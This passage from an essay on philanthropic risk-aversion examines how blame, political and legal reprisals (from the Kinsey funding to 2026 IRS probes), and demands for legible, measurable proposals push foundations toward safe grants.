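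Smart describes three funders that seem to have been too cautious. A health funder that served disadvantaged people would not sign petitions for wider public health insurance or for work on the 2020 census. An education funder thought it too risky to talk about segregation. A social justice funder held back from issues in a growing Latino community because it feared being accused of supporting illegal behaviour. The health funder may have had a legal reason, since tax law restricts lobbying by private foundations. A legal reason seems less likely for the education funder.

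### Family boards and short summaries

In family foundations, trustees may also feel answerable to the founders, even after the founders have died. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Expanding Your Comfort Zone* (2016) illustrates this with an invented board whose money came from timber. A program officer recommends an environmental group as low-risk because it has sound finances and a proven education programme. The founders' son is thinking about the family's name, and objects that his parents would "roll over in their graves" because the group once campaigned against the family's friends in the industry. One of his sisters suggests giving the money anonymously.

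Some heirs are willing to take risks. Carrie Avery, president of the Durfee Foundation, which is funded by her family's label-making fortune, argues that most family fortunes began with someone who took large risks and that families should follow that example. At the Chartrand Foundation in Florida, the parents prefer established organisations, while their son and daughter are more interested in new ideas and riskier groups. The family set up separate funds for the two of them so that neither has to persuade the whole family first.

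Most trustees serve part-time and depend on what staff send them. The Roy A. Hunt Foundation has more than 30 family members as trustees, and its staff summarise each applicant's financial health as a green, yellow or red light. A trustee who sponsors a proposal with a red light can withdraw it or "go to bat" for it with the family. The lights are a reasonable way to spot an organisation that is about to run out of money, but they don't measure how much good a project would do if it worked, and the case for a long shot depends on that. A young organisation with an important idea and six months of cash would get the same light as a failing one with no ideas.

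### Proposals the board never sees

*The Insider's Guide to Grantmaking* warns program officers that they may champion a proposal "to the bitter end", see the group reject it, and then have to tell the applicant. An officer who has been through this a few times has good reason to drop doubtful proposals early.

Smart says this happens at every level, with each person guessing what the next one up will accept. Senior staff put more effort into managing the board's tolerance for risk than into asking whether the foundation needs to take more risk. Program staff respond to new ideas with guarded interest or scepticism, because enthusiasm for something unproven could look reckless.

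Officers' guesses about what a board will approve are hard to correct. Suppose officers send up only proposals that they think have at least a 90 percent chance of approval. The board will then approve nearly everything it sees and may conclude that it is open-minded, while the officers will conclude that it likes safe grants. Nobody finds out whether the trustees would have approved a stranger project, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of what else a board would accept.

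Screening can also serve applicants. Open Philanthropy's guidelines told staff to get explicit approval from decision-makers before expressing "strong interest" to a possible grantee. Michael Levine, who described the rule on the organisation's behalf, said it was meant to keep groups from wasting time on projects the funder would never seriously consider. Silently dropping a proposal would save the applicant just as much time, but when officers have to ask for approval, decision-makers hear about the idea.

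### What blame is good for

A foundation that never blamed anyone might pay a trustee's cousin for a useless project or keep funding a charity that wastes its grants. Federal tax law bars most deals between a private foundation and its insiders, but it doesn't penalize an officer for being lazy, and foundations have no customers who would notice. Even well-chosen long shots usually fail, so an officer who funds friends or skips the research can excuse a failed grant as a worthwhile risk.

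In the model, blame does more to encourage careful work on routine grants than on long shots. If careful work raises a routine grant's chance of success from 80 to 100 percent, the extra care is worth 0.2 units of credit to the officer without blame. With blame of 1 it is worth 0.4, because it also prevents failures. If careful work raises a long shot's chance from 5 to 10 percent, and a hit brings 12 units, the extra care is worth 0.6 units without blame and 0.65 with it. Blame therefore doubles the reward for care on the routine grant but adds only about 8 percent on the long shot, where it also discourages the officer from trying at all. This is a good reason to keep blame for failed routine grants and to treat long shots differently.

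Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer recommend rewarding people for how well they decide rather than for how things turn out. For a risky grant, a manager could ask whether the officer talked to critics, wrote down the odds of success in advance and disclosed any ties to the grantee. These checks catch carelessness and favouritism without punishing bad luck. But officers can also protect themselves by producing more paperwork, and careful documents are easiest to write for conventional projects.

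Mark Kramer, then managing partner of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, argued in *Foundations Don't Understand What It Means to Take Risks* that a foundation without a clear focus and solid evaluation can't learn to judge risk, so telling it to be bolder doesn't help. This is a fair objection to praising risk for its own sake. It is less convincing for research that may take 20 years to produce results, because the foundation must choose its next grants before it can learn much from evaluation.

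### Judging whole portfolios

Several advisers suggest judging an officer's grants together. The National Center for Family Philanthropy recommends a deliberate mix of high-risk and low-risk grants, and the Ettingers, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, suggest giving staff explicit permission to include some riskier projects. Judging grants together makes a failed one less conspicuous, because the officer can point to the mix instead of defending each grant alone.

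One officer makes too few grants for luck to even out. Suppose an officer makes 20 independent long shots, each with a 10 percent chance of doing as much good as 12 routine successes. On average, the 20 grants do as much good as 24 routine successes. But the officer has a 12 percent chance of seeing every grant fail, and a 39 percent chance of doing less good than a colleague with 20 routine successes. If the foundation makes 200 such grants, its chance of doing less good than 200 routine successes would produce is about 20 percent. So it makes more sense to judge the foundation's long shots together than to compare officers by their results, especially if most of the successes are still years away.

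### Reserving money for risky grants

Another proposal is to set aside discretionary funds for risky investments, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Select Domains of Risk in Philanthropy* (2019) lists among its remedies. The closest thing to a test of this idea comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that funds much of the country's basic research.

From 1990 to 2006, program officers throughout the National Science Foundation (NSF) could make Small Grants for Exploratory Research without sending them to outside reviewers. They made nearly 5,000, averaging about $54,000 each, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The scheme began as a pilot in NSF's engineering directorate, whose head, Nam Suh, considered a few failed grants an unavoidable result of funding innovative research. The pilot led NSF's director to extend the scheme in 1989,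 according to Robohub's *Funding high risk proposals at the National Science Foundation*.

The rules let officers spend up to 5 percent of their budgets on these grants, but they spent about 0.6 percent. The grants seem to have worked well. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) linked more than 10 percent of the projects to transformative results. The officers may have picked only the most promising ideas, so eight times as many grants might not have done as well, but the results give no obvious reason for using so little of the allowance.

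The Good Science Project, whose newsletter covers research funding, blames the low use of the NSF scheme on officers' nervousness. Scientists regard outside review as essential, so an officer who skipped it took a personal risk. NSF replaced the scheme in 2009, but one successor, for early and untested ideas, was also underused. In 2014 its spending was a fifth of what some senior officials wanted, and in 2021 it made fewer awards than in any year since its full launch.

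The 5 percent was a limit on exploratory grants, though, not money reserved for them. Seiken explained in *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics* that the money came out of each program's ordinary budget, so every exploratory grant left less for projects that reviewers had approved. Staff made few risky grants when NSF permitted them, but NSF did not test what staff would do with money they could spend only on such grants.

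The Good Science Project has also proposed hiring managers whose only job is to make small, fast grants. In the credit-and-blame model, an officer in that job has no routine grant available, so the alternative to a long shot is to do nothing, which brings 0 instead of 1. With blame set at 1, the officer then needs H to be more than 9 rather than 19, which is close to the 10 that expected value requires.

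A reserve loses this advantage if the money can easily go back to safe grants. The National Center for Family Philanthropy passes on a suggestion that foundations keep a small flexible budget for unexpected opportunities and give whatever is left in December to their core grantees. This avoids pressure to spend on bad ideas, but it gives a nervous officer a safe and popular use for the money. If the money can't go back to safe grants, and leaving it unspent brings as much blame as a failed grant, the officer does better by funding any long shot, however poor. A board that sets up such a fund therefore still has to look at how the officer chooses grants, preferably before anyone knows the results.

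## How politicians, the press and the law can punish a funder

Even a foundation that doesn't blame its staff for failed grants may still have reason to fear outsiders. They can make it lose money, time and allies, sometimes over a single grant, though they can't remove its trustees. The harm can extend well beyond that grant, because a tax applies to all of a foundation's income and an investigation takes up staff time meant for other projects.

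| Who | What they can do | How one grant can hurt the whole foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Hold hearings, raise taxes, change the payout and lobbying rules | A grant angers a committee, which writes a rule that covers every later grant |
| Tax authorities and prosecutors | Audit, fine, bring charges, revoke tax exemption | Officials question one grant and demand records of many. Without its exemption, the foundation pays ordinary tax on all its income |
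| Journalists | Publicise an embarrassing grant | The story gives legislators a subject and other reporters a reason to search the rest of the grant list |
| Co-funders | Leave shared projects, freeze payments | They withdraw to protect their own names, and the foundation has to fill the gap or watch its grantees shrink |
| Critics of the donor's business | Describe grants as serving the donor's commercial interests | Suspicion about one grant spreads to everything the donor pays for |

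These groups often prompt one another to act. A newspaper reports on a grant, legislators ask about it at a hearing, and the newspaper then covers the hearing.

### Rockefeller money and the Kinsey reports

Alfred Kinsey, a zoologist at Indiana University, studied wasps before he began interviewing Americans about their sex lives. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Funding a Sexual Revolution* traces his funding through the Rockefeller Foundation's records. His first grant, in 1941, was $1,600 from a National Research Council committee that the foundation financed and that had usually preferred studies of animals. By 1947 Kinsey was receiving $40,000 a year, half of what the foundation gave the committee. He complained of arrests and visits from sheriffs, but Alan Gregg, the foundation's director of medical sciences, kept supporting him.

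Kinsey's 1948 book on men became a best-seller and drew attacks from religious leaders, but the trustees stayed calm. One of them, James Dickey, wrote that the controversy was far smaller than he had expected. The foundation worried more about the scientific criticism, because Kinsey's interviewees were too often white and college-educated to represent the country. It sent statisticians to Indiana, but Kinsey rejected their advice to use smaller samples. In May 1949 the board still agreed to three more years of support, provided that Kinsey put his royalties into the research.

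Then, in 1952, a House committee under Eugene Cox questioned the heads of the big foundations. It concluded that the foundations were making good use of their privileges, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Private Foundations Charged With Subversion*. A second committee, under Carroll Reece, was much more hostile. Its research director, Norman Dodd, accused foundations of supporting communism, and Bryn Mawr College's *The Dodd Report* notes that he singled out Kinsey's research. By then Kinsey had published a second book, on women, which caused even more outrage than the first. Dean Rusk, the Rockefeller Foundation's president, sent the committee a sworn statement rejecting "bizarre innuendoes", according to Time's *We Pay Our Way*. The foundation's funding for sex research ended that same year, 1954.

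Political fear is a plausible reason the foundation stopped funding Kinsey, since it had kept paying through the publicity of 1948 and stopped during a congressional investigation. But it had other reasons too, according to the archive's account. Gregg had become a vice president and no longer oversaw the grant, and Warren Weaver, who took it over, strongly opposed it. The foundation also thought Kinsey's royalties were large enough for him to pay for the work himself, and it was tired of the controversy. The case is therefore weaker evidence that the foundation gave in to Congress than the dates suggest.

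Kinsey suffered more than the foundation did. He had warned Gregg in 1949 that the public would read a withdrawal as a vote of no confidence, and after 1954 he struggled to find other funders. He died in 1956 with much of his research unpublished. The foundation had to answer accusations of subversion, but according to *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty* (Fishman, 2020), Congress did not impose tighter rules on private foundations than on other charities until 1969.

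### Ford's grants and the Tax Reform Act of 1969

Wright Patman, a congressman from Texas, began investigating foundations in 1961. He thought rich families used them to avoid tax and keep control of their companies. His reports described real abuses but also contained inaccurate data, and they led the Treasury to conduct its own study. In 1965, after examining 1,300 foundations, the Treasury reported that a minority were guilty of serious abuses and proposed new laws to address them.

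Congress did not act for four years. Less than a week before the House opened hearings in 1969, the *New York Times* reported that the Ford Foundation had given a total of $131,000 to eight former aides of Robert Kennedy, the senator assassinated the year before. The grants let them spend up to a year traveling or doing almost anything else they wished. McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president, told the committee that the grants were educational. One member replied that they looked more like severance pay. Another said he had arrived friendly to foundations and left thinking they might have to be "brought down a peg".

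The committee also asked about Cleveland. In 1967 Ford gave the local branch of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) $175,000, according to Capital Research Center's *The Ford Foundation, the 1967 Cleveland Mayoral Election* (2021). Part of the grant paid to register Black voters before the election that made Carl Stokes the city's first Black mayor. Bundy said Ford had never considered how a registration drive might affect a candidate, but few on the committee believed him.

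Fishman connects several of the Act's rules to particular grants.

| What angered Congress | Rule that followed |
|---|---|
| Ford's grants to Robert Kennedy's former aides | Grants to individuals for travel or study must serve a set purpose, such as producing a report or improving a skill |
| Ford's grant to CORE in Cleveland | Foundations can fund voter registration only through nonpartisan groups that work in at least five states and in more than one election |
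| Ford's support for a school experiment in Brooklyn, which led to a teachers' strike | Foundations must account in full for grants to organisations that are not public charities |
| Grants that the businessman Frederick Richmond's foundation announced while he was running against Congressman John Rooney | Foundations cannot spend money to influence a specific election |

Foundations also had to get the tax authorities to approve their selection procedures before making grants to individuals, as the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation* explains.

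Other parts of the Act had little to do with controversial grants. It banned financial dealings between foundations and their insiders, set a minimum yearly payout, taxed investment income and tightened the limits on lobbying. It also made foundations cut their holdings in any one company to less than 20 percent, though some had up to 35 years to do it (HistPhil, 2020). A Senate committee wanted to end each foundation's tax exemption after 40 years, but the full Senate rejected this. The final bill passed the House by 381 votes to 2 and the Senate by 71 to 6.

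Ford was only partly to blame for this. Fishman traces most of the significant changes to the Treasury report or to complaints from as far back as the 1940s, and thinks the hearings had their most direct effect on the rules about what foundations may fund. The new rules applied to every foundation, so one that had only ever paid for hospital wings now faced the same paperwork as Ford and paid the same rate of tax on its investments.

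### Staff and procedure as a defence

*Trouble in Foundationland* (Frumkin, 2004) argues that foundations responded to the Tax Reform Act of 1969 by changing how they worked. Before the Act, most had small staffs, and the best way to get a grant was often to know a trustee. Trustees traded favours so that each could support a preferred charity. After 1969 that system was hard to defend to a hostile congressman. The Council on Foundations, the field's national association, urged its members to publish annual reports, describe themselves as public trusts and hire professional staff.

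The new staff needed reasons for their choices that would stand up to criticism. They began asking for detailed proposals for particular projects, and later for reports on how the money had been used, instead of giving a respected organisation money to spend as it liked. Many foundations asked lawyers to review every grant. Frumkin also thinks professionals have to justify themselves more than donors do, because they can't tell a critic that the money is theirs.

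Frumkin's figures support this. Between 1966 and 1972, foundations' administrative costs rose from 6.4 to 14.9 percent of the value of their grants. Part of the increase came before the Act, since the share had already reached 8.7 percent in 1969. Staff backgrounds changed more slowly. The share of professional staff in Frumkin's sample who came from other foundations rose from 16 percent in the early 1970s to 42 percent by the late 1980s, while the share from universities fell from 38 to 18 percent.

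Frumkin complains that all this made giving more neutral and uniform. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Ironies of Foundation Regulation* similarly claims that many large foundations moved to the "soft and safe center" on pressing social problems. But the figures on costs and hiring measure how bureaucratic foundations became, which isn't the same as how cautious they were. The old system of swapping favours between trustees can't have produced many bold grants either. And the Council promoted professional staff partly to fight timidity. Tax lawyers and accountants were telling foundations to make only the most obviously safe grants, and the Council hoped that staff who knew their fields would ignore that advice.

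People who lived through the change also disagreed about how long its effects lasted. Seven years after the Act, Wadsworth concluded in *Private Foundations and the Tax Reform Act of 1969* that nobody really knew its total effects. Alan Pifer, who led the Carnegie Corporation through the hearings and resented the new rules at the time, said in a much later interview, quoted by the Capital Research Center, that foundations were no longer suffering from them. Frumkin is probably right that the Act sped up the growth of staff and paperwork, but the claim that paperwork led to safer grants rests mainly on argument.

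### Government pressure in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the tax on foundations' investment income from 1.39 percent to as much as 10 percent. The top rate would have applied to foundations with at least $5 billion in assets. A foundation of that size with $500 million of investment income would have paid $50 million a year instead of about $7 million. The Senate removed the increase before the bill became law in July.

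Pressure through law enforcement has lasted longer. In September 2025, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed a memorandum on domestic terrorism that directed the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and other agencies to look into the funding of political violence. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), critics in the Senate say the memorandum treats views such as "anti-capitalism" as signs of terrorism. They add that in December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told law enforcement to map the financial sponsors of "Antifa-aligned extremists" and pursue tax crimes.

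In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported on an internal IRS memo showing that the agency had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of this campaign. *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Political Wire, 2026) says the pages the newspaper saw did not name the subjects or give the cases' current status. *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Walker, 2026) says the memo also described a review of organisations that officials believed were funding protests outside an immigration jail in Newark. It is not publicly known whether any of the cases involves a foundation.

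The Open Society Foundations, George Soros's network, face a more specific threat. *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit* (Franey, 2026), a *New York Post* article, reported that aides to the Treasury secretary were drafting a plan that could end the tax exemptions of Open Society and two other groups. The newspaper estimated that the network would have owed $163.6 million for 2024 at the ordinary corporate rate of 21 percent. A tax bill like that would leave less money for every cause the network supports, including uncontroversial ones.

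This was a report of plans from unnamed sources, and revoking an exemption can take years. Federal law also makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for senior officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. The head of the IRS, Frank Bisignano, told senators earlier in 2026 that the president's statements about his opponents had "no influence" on the agency. Still, an investigation can be expensive even if it finds nothing. *Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat* (2026), a partisan report by Democrats on the Committee on House Administration, says nonprofits have had to spend scarce money on their defense instead of their work.

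### What other funders did

The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights group that tracks extremists, lost an important source of money without a conviction. In April 2026 the Justice Department indicted it on fraud charges over its use of paid informants inside far-right organisations. In August prosecutors charged the SPLC's former chief financial officer, Heidi Beirich (Goudsward, 2026, *US Justice Department charges former Southern Poverty Law Center executive*). She pleaded not guilty.

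After the April indictment, Vanguard Charitable, Fidelity Charitable and Charles Schwab's DAFgiving360 stopped passing on donations to the group. All three run donor-advised funds, accounts that let people take a tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. About a quarter of individual giving in the United States goes through these funds. Simani (2026) found in *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities* that major sponsors of these funds had kept paying other institutions in serious legal trouble. A former general counsel of Vanguard Charitable told ProPublica that sponsors cut charities off to protect their own reputations.

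A sponsor handling other people's money might reasonably pause grants to an organisation accused of defrauding its donors, but the uneven treatment makes it harder to believe that the sponsors were applying a neutral rule. *If Federal Courts Don't Trust Trump's DOJ, Should Civil Rights Funders?* (Rush, Marks and Schulkin, 2026) questions whether it is prudent to defer to the Justice Department when judges have lost confidence in it. *Judges and Grand Juries Reject Trump's Efforts to Investigate* (Schulkin, Goodman and Khan, 2026) lists cases in which courts and grand juries rejected the administration's subpoenas, search warrants and indictments. If indictments have become less reliable evidence of wrongdoing, a policy of freezing grants after every indictment lets prosecutors cut off a charity's funding before a trial.

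Some foundations have also moved away from targets of political criticism. The *New York Times* reported in August 2025 that the Gates Foundation was ending its work with funds managed by Arabella Advisors, a consultancy that Republicans had attacked for its links to Democratic causes. The foundation called this a business decision and said it wanted to work more directly with its grantees. Outsiders can't easily test that explanation, because a foundation trying to avoid political criticism would have reason to say the same thing.

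Others have resisted together. Beginning in April 2025, hundreds of foundations signed a public statement defending their freedom to decide what to fund. Signing is easy, but a joint statement makes it harder for an administration to single out one critic. Donors have organised as well. Free Your DAF's *A Toolkit for DAF Holders* tells account holders how to complain about the SPLC freeze or move their money to another sponsor. Sponsors now have a reason to resist pressure, because giving in can lose them customers.

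### Attacks on funders of AI safety

Grants for AI safety attracted political attention once the US government began to consider regulating AI. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid fellows to work on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics accused the network of steering lawmakers' attention towards remote catastrophes and away from present harms. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which could gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Horizon said it did not push a particular policy agenda.

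Open Philanthropy began making grants on AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, so it can't have taken up the subject to help that company, though it could have acquired a conflict of interest later. The worry about fellows is harder to dismiss than the accusation about companies, because a funder that pays people to advise legislators has influence even if it never tells them what to say.

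Grantees have come under attack too. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that Open Philanthropy had supported, should have registered as a foreign agent. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it and asked who funded them. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. Two of the groups, Encode and the Midas Project, denied that he was funding them. Answering a subpoena like this can take a small nonprofit weeks of work, and a donor who values privacy may decide to give elsewhere.

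Moskovitz has worried about political retribution, but these episodes show suspicion and legal expense, not a penalty imposed on a funder. They also concerned influence over policy, so these critics would have had much less to object to if a funder had paid only for laboratory research on AI safety.

### When caution about reputation is reasonable

A foundation that turns down a grant for fear of scandal isn't necessarily being timid. Suppose a controversial grant of $1 million would do as much good as three ordinary grants of the same size, but could start a scandal that costs the foundation $30 million it would have spent on 30 ordinary grants. If the chance of scandal is p, the expected value of the controversial grant, measured in ordinary grants, is

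3 − 30p.

The foundation should make the controversial grant if it is worth more than one ordinary grant, which requires the chance of scandal to be below about 6.7 percent. At 2 percent, the controversial grant is worth 2.4 ordinary ones. At 10 percent, it is worth nothing, and turning it down protects other grantees who had no part in the dispute.

Nobody knows p, and staff who remember one famous scandal may overestimate it. If the true chance is 1 percent and the foundation believes it is 10 percent, it gives up a grant worth 2.7 ordinary ones. The foundation may also overlook the harm from withdrawing from a grant it has already made. Kinsey's warning about a vote of no confidence applies to any grantee whose main funder leaves during a controversy. Critics who get one grant cancelled also have a reason to go after the next.

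Some of the damage can also fall on other foundations. Ford's grants contributed to rules that bound thousands of funders who had no say in those grants, so counting only Ford's own losses would have understated the risk. Yet avoiding every grant that might offend Congress would have meant refusing to help Black citizens register to vote. Whitney Young of the National Urban League told senators in 1969 that the proposed law looked bad to Black Americans, many of whom saw it as a backlash against civil rights.

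Reprisals do happen, but less often than threats of them. The Reece Committee's accusations did not lead to a law like the 1969 Act, and the Senate dropped the tax increase proposed in 2025. But the 1969 Act was a lasting penalty, and the SPLC did lose donations. The outcome of the current investigations is unknown. We can't tell from past cases how likely an ordinary grant is to bring reprisals, because historians and reporters write about the grants that caused trouble, not the far larger number that nobody noticed.

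None of these penalties was for a project that failed. Kinsey produced two widely read books, and many people thought the Cleveland registration drive had been too effective. Fear of politicians and reporters can therefore explain why a foundation avoids elections, race or sex, but not why it would avoid uncontroversial work that will probably fail.

Politicians' ridicule may also discourage foundations from funding work that sounds strange. At the 1969 hearings, Patman mocked the Mellon family's Bollingen Foundation for funding research on medieval tombstones in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and asked why the family did not care more about poverty in Pittsburgh. Bollingen had also supported work by Carl Jung, Isaiah Berlin and Vladimir Nabokov. Congress did not ban grants for obscure research, but a trustee who had heard Patman might well have preferred to fund work that was easier to explain.

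## How evaluation favours projects that are easy to explain

A project is legible if an outsider can check its purpose, method and results without special knowledge. Handing out a million bed nets is legible, because anyone can count nets. Foundations ask for written plans and figures so they can compare projects and hold applicants to their promises. These documents leave out some facts about a project, which can include the best reasons to fund an unusual idea.

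### One proposal, six steps

Imagine a parasitologist who has spent ten years treating malaria in one district. Some villagers there hardly ever fall ill, though mosquitoes bite them as often as they bite the neighbours, and no known genetic protection seems to explain it. She wants $900,000 over three years to find out why. She thinks the work has about a 5 percent chance of leading to a new kind of drug, and she can't yet say what experiments she would run in the second year.

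She looks up a foundation that works on malaria. Its published strategy covers bed nets and vaccine delivery in three countries, and it considers only applicants it has invited. Many people in her position would give up here, and the foundation would never hear of the idea. A narrow strategy does help staff get to know a field well and keeps outsiders from wasting weeks on hopeless proposals. But Thomas Scanlon writes in *Notes on the Limitations of Strategic Philanthropy* that the Public Welfare Foundation "went too far" when it tightened its objectives. The printed version in Nonprofit Quarterly (2013) highlights a warning that donors who shut out outside ideas will "cut off a source of creativity".

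Suppose a program officer hears her speak at a conference and invites her to apply. The form allows 300 words for "evidence of effectiveness". Her evidence is ten years of noticing which families stay well, and most of it won't fit. She also has doubts that the officer would want to know about, but listing them would make her application look weaker. So she instead proposes a trial of a new diagnostic test, which will let her collect the blood samples she needs, and mentions the healthy villagers in one sentence.

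Nonprofit AF's *How "strategic philanthropy" has harmed our sector* tells funders that grantees lie to them "a lot" because they need the money. *Projects, People and Processes* (Karnofsky, 2017) says that once applicants can write to fit fixed criteria, competition may soon force all of them to do it. Even applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety work, have reason to make their plans quick to understand.

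Next the foundation asks for a theory of change, an account of how a project's activities will lead to the intended results. Hers has five steps: find what protects the villagers, turn it into a possible drug, test the drug, get it approved and get it to patients. If each step has a 55 percent chance of working, the project has a 5 percent chance of success. At 95 percent per step, it has a 77 percent chance. A diagram of the steps looks the same in both cases. It also has no place for unexpected discoveries, so many basic researchers either drop out at this stage or pretend to know where their work will lead.

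Darren Walker, who later ran the Ford Foundation, encountered such diagrams when he applied for grants for a development group in Harlem. He and his colleagues "sometimes felt imprisoned by logic frameworks", according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Strategic Philanthropy Crowd*.

The parasitologist then agrees to milestones, including 200 blood samples by month six and 400 by month twelve. In month eight she notices that the healthiest families all come from one valley. If she follows this up, she will miss her next target, so she keeps collecting samples. Kenneth Prewitt, a political scientist, argues that foundation officers needn't be embarrassed about failing to anticipate everything, but should be if fixed targets get in the way of "commonsense adjustments".

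The foundation chooses outcome measures it can track within three years, such as samples, people tested and papers published. These leave out a new drug, the main reason to make the grant, because it would take perhaps fifteen years. People also tend to remember simple figures. A staff member at the Robin Hood Foundation, which fights poverty in New York, worried that people remember a "seven-to-one" ratio of benefits to costs however many papers explain its weaknesses. Brest reports the remark in *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents*, a 2015 essay that otherwise defends careful measurement. The parasitologist can't offer such a ratio, because hers could be anything from zero to thousands to one.

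Finally the officer writes a page for the trustees, who will ask what results they can expect in three years. Karnofsky thinks officers often recommend the grants they can easily justify over the ones they think best. Here the page describes a trial of a diagnostic test, so the trustees vote on the trial and never see the original idea.

Mild filtering at each step can be enough to produce this effect. As an invented example, suppose conventional proposals have a 95 percent chance of getting through each of the six steps unchanged, and unconventional proposals have an 80 percent chance. Then 74 percent of the conventional proposals would reach the board intact, compared with only 26 percent of the unconventional ones. To measure the real percentages, a foundation would have to track people who never applied.

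### How measured work crowds out the rest

The parasitologist's decision to keep collecting samples follows a pattern that economists have modelled. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure some of them much better than others. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured result, and decides how to divide effort among the tasks. The employer looks for the bonuses that make the following sum as large as possible:

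B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here t stands for the effort put into each task, B for its benefit to the employer and C for its cost to the worker. In the last term, α stands for the bonus rates, Σ for the random error in the measures and r for the worker's dislike of risk. This term is the cost of making the worker's pay depend partly on luck.

In the main version of the model, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort. A bonus for one task therefore draws effort away from the others, because time spent on them doesn't earn that bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for any task that competes with it. Sometimes the employer should pay no bonus, even for a task it can measure well. That last result assumes people will do some work without a bonus, which seems a safe assumption about most charity staff.

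Their example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics say would make teachers neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Suppose a school's staff have ten hours a week to divide between test preparation and encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and the good done in each area is ten times the square root of the hours, so four times the hours do twice as much good. Five hours on each gives a total of 44.7, while ten hours on test preparation alone gives 31.6. Teachers who work only for the bonus would have to put in 20 hours to do as much good as they did without it in ten hours split evenly.

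Foundations seldom pay bonuses, but they can reward grantees by renewing their grants and officers by praising them. If renewal depends on the number of samples, the grantee will collect samples. If a foundation judges officers by how many of their grants meet their milestones, officers will spend less time learning about fields where nobody can set sensible milestones. Measurement has these effects when people expect rewards to depend on it. A foundation could count samples and ignore the count when it decides on renewal, but its grantees might not believe that the count is ignored.

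Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a partial remedy, putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A foundation could judge the officer in charge of vaccine delivery by doses delivered and give exploratory research to a colleague whom it judges differently. An officer who does both is likely to favour vaccine delivery over research.

### Numbers as an answer to distrust

This model explains what happens once an institution rewards measured results, but not why institutions want so many measures. The historian of science Theodore Porter (1996) gives a political answer in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*. He argues that people adopt numbers and impersonal rules when outsiders distrust their judgment. A close group can rely on experience and unwritten understandings, but someone who has to convince strangers needs reasons they can check, which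 is why Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance".

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, is Porter's main example. A 1936 law let it build flood-control projects only if it found that their benefits exceeded their costs. At first the law hardly constrained the engineers, because the congressmen who supervised them wanted projects for their own districts. Then electricity companies and railways, which didn't want competition from public dams and canals, began attacking the Corps's estimates at hearings.

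The Corps had even more trouble with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California, and their different methods of counting benefits gave contradictory answers. The fight lasted more than a decade. Officials then pushed for uniform methods to prevent another one, which left the agencies less free to use their own judgment. On this account, the engineers calculated in such detail because they had powerful opponents, not because they naturally loved numbers.

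American accountants lost a similar argument in the 1920s and 1930s. Their leaders said that figures alone often mislead and that investors needed an accountant to interpret them, but regulators insisted on standard categories. Porter sees almost exclusive reliance on rules and figures as a mark of a weak profession, one that outsiders don't trust to use discretion.

Program officers look like a weak profession in this sense, because they have no licence or agreed body of knowledge, and trustees can overrule them. "I've followed her work for years and I trust her" may sound like favouritism, whereas "200 samples by June" does not. Frumkin's account of foundations demanding more paperwork after the 1969 hearings also fits the thesis.

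The thesis fits trustees less well. Usually nobody can dismiss them, so they should feel free to rely on judgment. Letts (2014) finds it "confounding" that such independent institutions constrain themselves so much. Distrust inside the foundation may partly explain this, since part-time trustees can't easily check what officers tell them. Admiration for business methods, which has nothing to do with distrust, may also play a part.

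Funders can also use numbers to defend a decision they made for other reasons. The Hewlett Foundation cited measured outcomes when it closed its Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative. Hudson Institute's *Hewlett Foundation Should Be More Open About Shuttered Program* suggests that a new president with different interests may have mattered more. This is a critic's inference and hard to check, and impersonal reasons are useful partly because they make other motives hard to see.

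### The dispute over strategic philanthropy

Business methods reached foundations largely under the name "strategic philanthropy". In 1999 Mark Kramer and the business scholar Michael Porter published an article in Harvard Business Review urging foundations to choose a few clear goals, research them thoroughly, state a hypothesis and learn from the results. Paul Brest took up similar ideas at the Hewlett Foundation in the early 2000s and later wrote a book, *Money Well Spent*, with Hal Harvey. Brest defines strategic philanthropy as setting clear goals, pursuing them with evidence-based strategies, and monitoring progress to correct course.

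By 2014 Kramer had doubts, which he set out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review with John Kania and Patty Russell. They distinguished simple problems such as building a hospital, complicated ones such as developing a vaccine, and complex ones such as improving a whole population's health. In a complex problem, many causes affect one another, and what works in one place may not work in another. They thought foundations were planning for complex problems as if the results were predictable, because trustees understandably wanted definite deadlines and outcomes they could credit to their own grants.

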